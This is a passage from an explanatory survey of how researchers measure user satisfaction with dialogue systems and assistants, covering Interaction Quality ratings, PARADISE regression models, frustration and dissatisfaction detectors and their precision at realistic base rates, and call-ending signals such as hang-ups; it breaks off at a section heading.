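Since live users are hard to poll, some researchers have outside judges do the rating. Their best-known measure is Interaction Quality. The standard dataset for it is LEGO, a collection of calls from the public to Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University telephone line that gave bus times in Pittsburgh.

Raters listen to a recording and score every exchange, meaning one system turn and the user's answer, from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). They try to take the caller's point of view and judge the whole call up to that moment. The guidelines in Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let’s Go Database (LEGOv2)* leave them limited freedom:

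- Every call starts at 5, and the score normally moves by at most one point per exchange.
- It may fall by two points for hot anger or sudden frustration, and straight to 1 if the call collapses.
- After a long bad stretch it should recover slowly, but a poor call that ends with a reasonable result should gain.
- A caller's anger need not lower the score, and raters should work out whether the system caused it.

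Under the last rule, Interaction Quality scores reflect the system's effect on the caller's mood, so the system could in principle still get a 5 when a caller is furious because the bus is late.

Ultes and Minker (2014), in *Interaction Quality Estimation in Spoken Dialogue Systems Using Hybrid-HMMs*, describe the original set of 200 calls and 4,885 exchanges. Three raters scored each exchange, and the median score became the label. The raters were advanced students of computer science and engineering, though the literature calls them experts. Their agreement was 0.54, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Ultes and Minker consider this quite good for a fine-grained task, because raters who notice the same problem one exchange apart count as disagreeing.

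In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, Ultes (2020) trained a neural network to predict the scores from facts the phone system already logs, such as whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident it was and whether the system had to repeat its question. Accuracy is measured as recall, calculated for each of the five scores and averaged, so guessing at random or always guessing the most common score gets 0.20. The network reached 0.54, compared with 0.69 for humans. Its prediction was within one point of the label 94% of the time, but that is a lenient test, because a program that always answered 4 would be within one point of three of the five possible scores.

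Ultes also found that earlier tests had inflated scores by putting parts of the same call into both the training and the test data, so a model could partly memorise the answers. Versions of the new network scored as high as 0.78 when tested this way. An older model that had scored 0.55 fell to 0.44 when tested only on calls it had never seen.

Much of a rating can be predicted from the previous one. When Ultes and Minker gave a model the raters' actual score for the previous exchange, its average recall was 0.82. When the model had to use its own estimate of that score, as an automatic rater would during a live call, recall dropped to 0.43.

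Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore, in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, tried the method on 120 calls to commercial customer-service systems, half about devices and half about hospitality. Their two raters agreed about as well as the LEGO raters did. On device calls, a model trained only on the bus calls achieved 94% of the rank correlation of a model trained on device calls, but the equivalent figure for hospitality was only 65%. The model trained on bus calls also tended to score exchanges too low. Of about 240 exchanges in the device calls that people had given the top score of 5, it gave 95 a 5 and 80 a 3. A company using it to decide when to bring in a human agent would interrupt many satisfied customers.

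### Experts against users

Ultes and colleagues tested whether an outsider's score can replace the user's own. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to the bus system and rated the exchanges as they went, and experts rated the recordings. The two sets of scores differed significantly but were clearly related, with a kappa of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0.66. That kappa is close to the 0.54 among the LEGO raters, which suggests that an outsider agrees with the caller roughly as well as with another outsider.

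Predicting users' scores from experts' scores worked less well. Ultes and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the expert scores and tested them on the users' scores. Average recall was 0.34 or 0.35 with every classifier. Even these figures may be too high, since exchanges from one call could appear in both training and test data. Classifiers trained on the users' own scores did better, at 0.36 to 0.50. A more complex model, which used the expert scores to track the user's likely satisfaction from exchange to exchange, reached at most 0.35.

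Ultes and colleagues nevertheless recommend expert ratings for most purposes, because they are cheaper, similar enough to users' ratings and easier to predict. The first two reasons are sound if the aim is to find calls that went wrong. The third is weaker, because a score that must start at 5 and normally moves one step at a time is bound to be easier to predict than one that users give freely, whether or not it is closer to what the caller felt. In the restaurant experiment, users chose their own starting point and didn't all start at 5.

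### PARADISE

Neither kind of rating explains why a conversation got its score. Developers often have to choose, for example, between a cautious system that gets more bookings right and a brisk one that wastes less of the user's time, so they need to know which matters more to users. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* (1997) using satisfaction ratings to find out. Developers measure success and drawbacks such as time taken across a set of conversations, find the weights that best predict users' ratings from these measures, and then score systems using those weights.

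Their example uses hypothetical data to compare two systems that give train times by phone. Agent A confirms everything with a yes-or-no question. Agent B includes its guess in the next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and leaves the user to object if the guess is wrong.

The first step is to write the task as an attribute-value matrix, a list of what the two sides must tell each other:

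| Attribute | Possible values | Correct value in one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of day | morning, evening | evening |
| Departure time | 6am, 8am, 6pm, 8pm | 8pm |

Each agent has 100 conversations, so there are 400 values to get right. Agent A ends up with 318 correct values and Agent B with 236, which gives actual agreement P(A) of 0.795 and 0.590. To estimate the agreement expected by chance, P(E), Walker and colleagues take each value's share of the 400, square it and add up the squares. This comes to 0.079 for both agents. Task success is then kappa:

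Agent A: κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

Agent B: κ = (0.590 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555.

Correcting for chance lets developers compare an easy task with a hard one, because a system choosing between two values will be right by luck more often than one choosing among fifty. Walker and colleagues note, though, that pooling all the attributes makes chance agreement look small and can inflate kappa. For departure cities alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and Agent A's kappa is 0.70.

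The next measures are costs, meaning anything a conversation should have less of. In the sample conversations, both agents find the same 8pm train, but Agent A takes 23 utterances and Agent B takes 10. Agent A's conversation includes 10 repair utterances, which deal with misunderstandings. Agent B's includes only half of one, because the user corrects the city and gives the time of day in a single utterance, and only the correction counts as repair.

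Kappa, utterances and seconds are on different scales, so the method converts each measure to a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

Across 16 invented users, conversations average 38.6 utterances, with a standard deviation of 18.9. The 23-utterance conversation therefore scores (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83, and the 10-utterance one scores −1.51.

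The final step is a linear regression of the users' satisfaction ratings on the z-scores. In the invented data, the number of utterances drops out because it adds almost nothing once the number of repairs is known (the two correlate at 0.91). What remains is

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances).

Together the two terms account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Agent A's eight users average 0.24 standard deviations above the mean on success but 0.69 above it on repairs, so A's performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B scores higher, at +0.44, despite getting far fewer values right. This is only tentative evidence that B performs better, because a difference this large would arise by chance almost 7% of the time. It is not evidence about real passengers, because Walker and colleagues made up the ratings.

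The method would separate the two hotel bookings that scored the same on every measure of success, because it would count the repeated requests for parking as repairs. Once a developer has the weights, the formula can estimate satisfaction from logs without asking anyone for a rating. Walker and colleagues caution against applying the weights to other systems or tasks before checking which factors still predict satisfaction.

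### How the models did on real systems

Results for real conversations never came near 92%. Möller and Ward report in *A Framework for Model-based Evaluation of Spoken Dialog Systems* that PARADISE models typically account for around 40% to 50% of the variation in the data they were fitted to. The models should do worse on new data, since a model should do best on the data it has seen.

Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, measured by how much. They fitted models to laboratory tests of two systems, then repeated the exercise leaving out one user at a time and predicting that user's ratings from everyone else's:

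| System | Users | Variation explained, same data | Variation explained, user left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home control | 28 | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Restaurant guide | 40 | 46.6% | 23.5% |

Engelbrecht and Möller argue that this matters less than it seems to, because evaluators rarely care about a single rating. When they averaged the predictions for each version of a system, the averages led to the right conclusions. Real and predicted satisfaction with the home system both fell quickly once it recognised fewer than 73% of words. The predictions also reproduced users' strong dislike of a synthetic voice, though not their preferences among human voices. So a PARADISE model can help a developer choose between two versions, but it can't reliably identify an annoyed customer. The test also doesn't show that a model works on a new system, because the user left out had tried the same system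 as the others.

Möller and Ward report that predictions carry over well to some new systems and badly to others. Hajdinjak and Mihelič got very different results at two stages of one project. In their first experiment, a hidden person both interpreted what callers said and decided how the weather service should respond. In the second, software made the decisions. After the researchers removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers, the models explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second. Before the outliers were removed, the figures were 44% and 18%.

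The two models had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, satisfaction fell mainly with the number of times the service said it had no data. In the second, that made no significant difference, and satisfaction depended on how often the system stopped to check something, how long tasks took and how well the system succeeded. Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute the change to the new software, which steered callers towards forecasts it did have. If reused with the new software, the first model would still have predicted lower satisfaction when the service said it had no data, even though this no longer bothered callers.

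They also argue that speech-recognition errors affect users' ratings so strongly that they hide other influences. If so, weights from telephone systems of the 1990s and 2000s are a poor guide to ratings of typed conversations with a current language model, which involve no speech recognition.

Results also differ between groups of users. Engelbrecht and colleagues found that people who were comfortable with technology lowered their ratings less after misunderstandings and rated confirmations and repetitions more favorably. The researchers concluded that different groups need different models. Their fullest model, which included such traits, explained 76% of the variation in turn-by-turn ratings, but it also used each person's two previous ratings, which a company wouldn't normally have.

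### Straight lines, single scores and borrowed goals

PARADISE assumes that each extra turn or repair changes satisfaction by the same amount. Möller and Ward doubt this because an inexperienced user needs a certain number of turns to complete a task, so a conversation far shorter than that is as sure a sign of trouble as a much longer one. A linear model can't capture this pattern because it must treat extra turns as either always better or always worse.

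Georgila's *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus* tested how much accuracy is lost by assuming that users' ratings depend linearly on the predictors. The data were 1,006 conversations with eight travel-booking systems from Communicator, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. Walker, Passonneau and Boland's *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2001) had applied PARADISE to 662 conversations from an earlier round. Georgila fitted the models to about half the conversations and tested them on the rest. For users' ratings of how easy the task was, predictions from ordinary linear regression correlated with the real ratings at 0.35, and those from the best nonlinear method at 0.50. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 12% and 25% of the variation in ratings, so even the best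 method left about three quarters unexplained.

The ratings in that study also cast doubt on a single satisfaction score. The best methods predicted ease of the task at 0.50, but whether users would want the system again at only 0.38, and whether they knew what they could say at 0.27. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite an objection by Kate Hone and Robert Graham that adding up survey answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing, and their own results suggest that the questions measure different things. In the first weather experiment, data from the logs accounted for less than 10% of the variation in whether people would use the service regularly, which is probably what a company most wants to know. Möller and Ward count between five and eight dimensions in users' judgements, including speed, mental effort and enjoyment. Users also weight these dimensions differently. For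 example, a frequent caller may find a smooth, sophisticated system unacceptable because it is slow.

The hardest assumption to avoid is that people with assigned goals react like people with their own. Calculating kappa requires an answer key, so someone has to know in advance what the user wants. Ultes observes that this usually means using simulated or recruited users. A recruit who asks for the evening train to Milano doesn't need to travel there, and nobody knows in which direction this biases the weights. A real passenger would presumably care more about getting the right train, which would raise the weight on success, but might also be less patient about being misheard, which would raise the weight on repairs.

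Interaction Quality needs no answer key, so researchers can apply it to callers who have their own goals. The callers in the LEGO recordings really needed a bus, but the students guessed how satisfied they were.

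## Detecting frustration and satisfaction from what users write

Few users answer surveys, but all of them send messages, which sometimes show how the conversation is going. Researchers have built many programs that try to detect emotion, frustration or satisfaction in these messages. Most are trained on, or tested against, the judgements of people who read the conversation afterwards. The programs do much worse when tested against what users themselves reported.

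### Seven labels for task conversations

*EmoWOZ* contains 83,617 user turns with emotion labels. Three crowdworkers labeled each turn after reading the conversation up to that point. Feng and colleagues derived the labels from three questions: what caused the emotion, whether it was positive or negative, and whether the user was polite about it. Politeness isn't part of the OCC theory, but they added it because an insult needs a different reply from a complaint. They dropped combinations that hardly ever occurred, which left six emotions and a neutral label:

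| Label | Cause and valence | Turns with a human operator | Turns with a learning machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | System, positive | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Dissatisfied | System, negative, polite | 1.3% | 34.8% |
| Abusive | System, negative, rude | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Apologetic | User, negative | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Excited | Event, positive | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Fearful | Event, negative | 0.5% | 0.1% |
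| Neutral | None | 71.9% | 59.8% |

The human operators are the crowdworkers who played the system in MultiWOZ. For the other column, Feng and colleagues had people talk to a system that was still being trained by reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 55% with simulated users at the start and 73% at the end, as judged by the people who used it. The researchers wanted examples from this early, error-prone stage, so 34.8% is not an estimate of how often a finished product annoys people.

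Users were dissatisfied much more often with the machine than with human operators, but their dissatisfaction was less obvious. Their messages to the machine were half as long, they almost never apologised, and they rarely mentioned an exciting trip or a frightening event. Feng and colleagues think users didn't look for sympathy from a machine because they didn't expect any. Labeling was harder because annotators often had to infer the emotion from a repetition or a misunderstanding. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.465 for conversations with the machine and 0.611 for those with human operators.

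### Why the earlier turns matter

One user in the collection needed a train that arrived by 15:15. The system offered one that left at 5:35 and arrived at 5:52, and the user asked it to confirm that this would arrive by 15:15. The question sounds neutral on its own but irritated when read after the system's offer.

Feng and colleagues measured how much the conversation history helps by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without it. The F1 for dissatisfaction rose from 0.351 with only the current message as input to 0.617 with the whole conversation so far. The history made almost no difference for satisfaction (0.888 and 0.891), presumably because satisfied users say "thank you". It lowered the F1 for apologies from 0.704 to 0.624, since "sorry" is easy to find without context.

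Even with the conversation history, all five models missed some complaints. In one example, a user asked for a taxi that left the hotel by 9:15, and the system asked what time they wanted to arrive. The user replied that they had just mentioned leaving by 9:15, and added "please". Every model classified this reply as neutral.

A detector can also fail when the kind of conversation changes. A model trained only on conversations with human operators had an F1 of 0.077 when detecting dissatisfaction in conversations with a machine. A model trained on the machine conversations reached 0.757 on those but only 0.112 on the human ones, even though both sets cover the same tasks in the same town. A company that buys a detector trained on someone else's conversations should expect at least some of this loss.

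### A test on real callers

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had a chance to measure the loss. They took 555 conversations from one week of calls to their company's phone system. In 270 of them the system was negotiating an appointment time, and in the other 285 it was acting as a receptionist and deciding where to send the call. After the three in-house annotators (whose kappa was 0.48) had settled their disagreements, the researchers compared several kinds of detector with the agreed labels:

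| Detector | Precision, frustrated | Recall, frustrated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment model, last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Emotion model trained on *EmoWOZ*, last message | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Signs of breakdown | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
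| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1, no examples | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The company was using the keyword list to detect frustration. The list consisted mainly of swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. Its perfect precision is based on only one or two flagged conversations, out of roughly 180 with a frustrated caller. Swearing is good evidence of frustration, but most frustrated callers don't swear at the system.

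Callers also said little overall, averaging about three words per turn, compared with more than ten in *EmoWOZ*. Their frustration showed mostly in what they repeated and rejected. That helps explain why a simple classifier did fairly well using measures such as the similarity of successive messages, the length of replies and the number of turns. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues fitted this classifier to their own kind of data, though, so its score of 0.71 isn't directly comparable with those of ready-made detectors.

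The language models received a written description of the task, a list of possible signs of frustration and the conversation. Most of their advantage over the sentiment model came from reading the whole conversation. With only the caller's last message and no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.67, barely more than the sentiment model's 0.65. With the whole conversation, GPT-4o rose to 0.86 and the sentiment model fell to 0.34, partly because it couldn't separate the caller's mood from the system's polite wording. When the system said "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", the apology dominated the sentiment of the whole conversation.

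Sentiment and emotion models also missed callers who calmly repeated a request, because the words weren't negative. All the methods made mistakes in long negotiations, where they often took repeated refusals for frustration. A caller may turn down four appointment times without being annoyed. The language models did poorly on calls of up to three turns, which contain little evidence of how the caller feels.

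GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and today's far more capable models would probably handle a long negotiation better. But a better model can't fix the labels, and the scores may be high partly because the models and the annotators used the same definition. The prompt told the models to look for repeated requests and rejected suggestions, and the annotators, who worked for the same company, had written guidelines that may well have listed similar signs.

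### How rare frustration ruins precision

The published precision and recall imply that about a third of the callers in the benchmark were frustrated. The share across all calls is probably lower, because Hernandez Caralt and colleagues deliberately chose the two call phases where frustration was most likely.

Without examples, GPT-4o flagged 96% of frustrated conversations and 17% of calm ones. If p is the share of conversations with a frustrated caller, then

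precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

With a third of callers frustrated, this gives

0.333 × 0.96 / (0.333 × 0.96 + 0.667 × 0.17) = 0.74,

as in the table. With 5% frustrated, the same detector has a precision of

0.05 × 0.96 / (0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.17) = 0.23.

So more than three out of four alarms would be false, although nothing about the detector has changed. The version of GPT-4o that saw two examples had a slightly lower macro-F1 on the benchmark, but it flagged only 3% of calm conversations. In 1,000 calls with 50 frustrated callers, the two would compare as follows:

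| | Frustrated callers flagged | Calm callers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 48 | about 162 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 33 | about 29 | 0.54 |

If each alarm brings in a human agent, the company would probably prefer the version with two examples, because the other would send agents to about 130 more calm callers to reach 15 more frustrated ones. If an alarm only makes the system offer a wider choice of times, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the other version's higher recall is worth having. The company can't choose between the versions by macro-F1, which doesn't account for the consequences of an alarm or how common frustration is on the live service.

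The calculation assumes the detector would flag the same share of calm callers everywhere. That may be too pessimistic, since calls without a long negotiation would give the detector fewer chances to go wrong. A company should check this by labeling a random sample of its own calls.

### Letting a language model write the rubric

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues wrote their list of signs by hand. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 work out the list from examples. They called the method SPUR and applied it to logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, in three steps:

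1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each one, it gives up to three reasons why the user seems satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. It condenses these reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present. If so, it rates the likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10, and otherwise the sign scores 0.

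The overall score is the total for satisfaction signs minus the total for dissatisfaction signs, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Suppose a user thanks the assistant (6), asks a follow-up question (3) and points out an error (8). The score is 6 + 3 − 8 = +1. A developer can see which signs produced the score, which isn't possible with a bare rating from a neural network.

SPUR reached an F1 of 0.754 on Copilot logs after learning from about 400 conversations. GPT-4 without a rubric scored 0.683, and a linear model using numerical representations of the text scored 0.733. These scores are averages weighted toward the more common class, so they may hide weak results on the rarer one.

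The rubric varied considerably between systems. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from MultiWOZ, F1 on MultiWOZ improved by 20.8%. Eight of the new rubric's ten signs of dissatisfaction were not in the Copilot rubric, including failed bookings and false confirmations. A hotel chatbot and a general assistant disappoint people in different ways, so a general-purpose rubric is a poor choice for either.

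GPT-4 was too expensive to run on billions of conversations, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to copy its decisions about two signs, gratitude and negative feedback. They then ran the classifiers on a week of live Copilot traffic. Thumbs ratings were more often positive than the feedback in users' messages, as users tended to use the thumbs for praise and to type their complaints. A company that counted only thumbs would have overestimated how satisfied its users were.

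That finding also exposes a weakness in SPUR, which learned to recognize dissatisfaction from users who clicked thumbs up or down. Users who complain in writing without clicking may complain differently, and the tests can't detect that difference because they treat thumbs ratings as the correct answer. Researchers still use the score as a proxy for the user's experience. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), for example, uses it to study what happens when an assistant's level of expertise doesn't match the user's.

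### A satisfaction estimator that always gave the same answer

Task conversations are mostly uneventful, so a satisfaction estimator can easily look accurate. In the labels that other researchers added to MultiWOZ, only about 6% of turns are dissatisfying. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested estimators on data with a larger share of dissatisfying turns.

The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last reply so that a satisfying turn became dissatisfying, or the reverse, and left everything before that reply unchanged. Two people, with a third to break ties, checked whether the change had worked, and the researchers kept only the 543 MultiWOZ conversations where it had. Nearly all of these went from satisfying to dissatisfying. The estimators had to judge each reply before the user answered it, which is harder than reading the user's reaction but would let a system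 correct itself in time.

A BERT model trained on the original labels classified 95.3% of the original replies correctly and 3.5% of the rewritten ones. It labeled every reply satisfying, so its accuracy on each set equaled the share of replies that were satisfying.

Language models that saw only a couple of examples appeared much sturdier. Mistral, for instance, was right about 80% of the original replies and 82% of the rewritten ones. Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that such models are more robust, but the counts behind the published percentages are less flattering:

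| Estimator | Original dissatisfying replies found (of 40) | Original satisfying replies wrongly flagged (of 811) | Rewritten dissatisfying replies found (of 524) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 19 | 22 | 14 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 198 | 465 |
| Mistral | 12 | 141 | 429 |

ASAP is a trained model that tracks user satisfaction from turn to turn. On the original conversations, it was clearly the best of the four, finding more real failures than the language models and raising far fewer false alarms. But it missed nearly all the rewritten failures, probably because it relied largely on the earlier turns, which still came from a conversation that was going well.

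Zephyr and Mistral did react to the last reply. But they found more than 80% of the failures GPT-4 had written and fewer than 40% of the ordinary failures, which suggests that GPT-4's were much more blatant. Zephyr flagged 213 of the original replies, but only 15 of those were dissatisfying. Both models are small and date from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The experiment is a strong reason not to trust high accuracy on lopsided data, but a weaker reason to replace trained estimators with prompted ones.

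### Labeling changes of emotion

All these labels describe a single turn or a whole conversation. Bian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction, Emotion Recognition, and Emotion State Transition Prediction*, set out to label how emotion changes during a conversation. Their dataset has 90,000 Chinese customer-service conversations about telephone and internet services, which they synthesized from transcripts of real calls.

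Annotators gave each user message one of seven labels: worry, anger, insult, disappointment, anxiety, gratitude or no emotion. Bian and colleagues reduced these to positive, neutral and negative, which makes nine possible transitions. They determined each transition by comparing the current message with the user's first meaningful one, ignoring everything in between. If a caller begins worried and ends by thanking the agent, the thanks count as a move from negative to positive, whether or not the caller became angry in between.

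The dataset is large but has serious problems. A script derived the satisfaction labels from the emotion labels, turning gratitude into "satisfied", the five negative emotions into "dissatisfied" and everything else into "neutral", and two students then checked the results. Nobody can therefore use these labels to find out whether emotion predicts satisfaction. The published counts are also inconsistent. About 53,000 transitions end in a positive state, yet only 11,661 messages are labelled as gratitude, the one positive emotion.

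The tests also used an artificial mix of messages, in which 56% were dissatisfied, compared with about 3% in the full dataset. On this easier mix, Llama 3, the best language model for transitions, reached a macro-F1 of 0.58. A company that ran it on ordinary calls would see precision fall even further than in the 5% example.

### What users themselves report

In all the work on task conversations so far, someone other than the user judged what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. It tested whether a detector could identify those replies from the user's next message. The data contained 824 messages from 107 English conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a marked reply.

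When a detector gives each message a score, changing the cut-off trades precision for recall. Saito and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages. The results below are for three of their detectors. The outlier detector looks for messages unlike the rest.

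| What the detector read | Small BERT, trained | GPT-5.1, no examples | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

None of these is much better than guessing. The small BERT model did almost as well from the assistant's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it, so the user's words added little. GPT-5.1 did worse with more context, unlike in *EmoWOZ*. In one case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was just a line of code. When GPT-5.1 could see the assistant's reply, it apparently took the change of direction as displeasure, but the user hadn't reported any.

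People would also misread some of the dissatisfied messages. One user was dissatisfied with a list of unusual uses for a brick. The user had asked for "10 more", received ten, and then asked for "5 more", so most readers would assume the user was enjoying the list.

The study is small, and the figures moved by several points depending on how Saito and colleagues divided the data. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have helped the trained models. GPT-5.1 may have been at a disadvantage because it was prompted to classify messages, and finely graded scores do better on this measure. In Polish, Spanish and Japanese, where there was even less data, adding the user's previous message no longer consistently helped the outlier detector.

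A larger study, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used 90 people's ratings of 6,474 assistant replies. The users, mostly students, chatted in Chinese to plan meals, gifts, trips or a course of study, and rated each reply from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or less as dissatisfied. A SPUR-style estimator running on the small model Qwen3-8B identified the dissatisfied turns with an F1 of 0.30.

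F1 rose to 0.37 when Wang and colleagues added a summary of how the same person had rated replies in other kinds of task and adjusted the scores to that person's habits. Even copying the person's rating of a similar past turn gave a correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings, while no judge without knowledge of the user got above 0.21. Ratings evidently depend partly on how generous the rater is. Using a newer model made little difference; on a smaller sample of 20 users, the full method scored 0.405 with Qwen3-8B and 0.416 with GPT-5.4-mini.

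These results fall well short of GPT-4o's F1 of 0.83 for frustrated callers on the phone benchmark. The tasks differ, since whole conversations contain more evidence than single turns, frustration is probably easier to see than mild dissatisfaction, and Wang and colleagues' judges didn't see the user's next message. Even without these differences, some gap would be expected. Annotators can only label what shows in the text, so a detector that reads the same text has a fair chance of agreeing with them, but neither can detect disappointment that a user didn't show.

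### Follow-up messages to general-purpose assistants

Developers of assistants still have to work with such messages because they have little else. Recent detectors use different lists of which kinds of follow-up are good or bad signs.

*TRACE* (2026) looks for corrections, rephrasings, requests for clarification, repeated requests, expressions of frustration, drifting away from the original aim and giving up. A language model states how confident it is that each signal is present. The program multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight and keeps the largest result:

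c = max(weight × confidence).

Corrections have a weight of 1.0, while expressions of frustration have only 0.5. A user who calmly writes that the right year is 1987 can therefore get a dissatisfaction score of 1.0, while one who writes "this is so frustrating" can get at most 0.5 for saying so. This weighting is a reasonable way to find the assistant's mistakes but an odd measure of how the user feels.

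*BoRP* (2026) rates the user's acceptance of the answers from 1 to 5. Insults and total rejection get 1, strong praise gets 5, and a user who says nothing either way gets 3. A user who asks a deeper question about the answer gets 4, and one who corrected something but clearly approved in the end can also get 4. Random changes of topic count as neutral. SPUR's rubric for Copilot, by contrast, lists a change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, and it includes an item called "correction" among its signs of satisfaction.

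Users often run into trouble, which helps explain the disagreement. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from April and May 2026. They defined friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The user and the assistant both contributed to the friction in 42% of those conversations, typically because the assistant misread an underspecified request.

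Most users then tried to fix the problem. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction they took some active step, usually by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing. How well this worked depended on the step:

| What the user did | Share with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler answer | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
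| Asked questions to clear up a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Repaired the misunderstanding directly (all types) | 61.8% |

"Productive" means that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. A correction shows that something went wrong, but most corrections were productive in this sense. A detector that counts every correction as a failure would therefore mislabel many conversations that ended well, perhaps including some the user enjoyed. Rewording a request without changing its substance worked less well, and the friction was clearly unproductive in 19.8% of such cases.

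Shao and colleagues didn't measure emotion. A user can have a productive argument with an assistant and still come away irritated. They also relied on a language model to categorize the conversations, because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations. They had tested each category beforehand on ten public conversations. The model initially agreed with them 56% of the time, and they revised its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Perfect agreement on the examples used for the revisions is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

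The analysis also misses users who reacted to trouble by closing the chat and starting again in a new one. A restart occurred in 0.8% of conversations with friction, but that figure counts only restarts within the same chat. Users who give up and leave write no follow-up message for a detector to analyze.

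## Drop-off, repeated requests, voice and face as signals

A company's logs can show when users hang up, abandon a task, ask for a human, repeat a request, interrupt or never return, even if those users write nothing. This evidence is easy to collect and covers every user, but people do each of these things for several reasons, only some of which involve frustration. Voice and facial expression have proved at least as hard to interpret, though they may seem to show feelings more directly.

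### Hang-ups and requests for a human

Developers of phone systems have long treated a hang-up as a sign of trouble. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011) describes an experimental call-routing system in which a human agent monitored the calls. The researchers counted a call as a problem if the customer hung up on the system or the agent took over.

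Terragni, Guedes and colleagues (2022), in *BETOLD*, applied the same idea to a commercial system that books phone-repair appointments. They sorted calls by how they ended:

- The caller hung up after getting what they wanted.
- The system forwarded the call, for instance because of a technical problem.
- The caller asked for a human.
- The caller hung up in any other circumstances.

The last two counted as breakdowns only if the call had reached its eighth turn. Some callers hang up at once because they don't want to talk to a machine, and no change to the conversation would keep them.

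The dataset has 4,508 breakdowns and 9,016 successful calls. A neural network given the transcripts detected breakdowns with an F1 of 0.80. Another, given only the system's own labels for each turn, such as "confirm" or "ask last name", reached 0.74, so a company could detect breakdowns nearly as well without keeping what customers said.

Both scores would probably be lower on a live service. Terragni and colleagues chose their calls so that a third were breakdowns, and precision would fall if breakdowns were rarer. They also cut off the successful calls at a random point, whereas the other calls ran up to the hang-up or the request for a human. The network therefore had to distinguish the last moments of a bad call from the middle of a good one, but a live system needs to give its warning earlier. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) addresses that harder task by monitoring the same kind of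 call turn by turn.

The labels also describe how a call ended rather than how the caller felt. Terragni and colleagues warn that a caller may ask for a human without any sign of frustration, and that the software sometimes mistakes another remark for such a request. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025), which uses the dataset to test breakdown detection, nevertheless describes these endings as signs of frustration. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, who work for the same company as Terragni's team, decided against such labels. They found that real callers often asked for a human, while the crowdworkers in *EmoWOZ* almost never did. A company can also change the number of requests without changing anyone's mood, by making the option to reach a human easier or harder to find.

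### Leaving because the need is met

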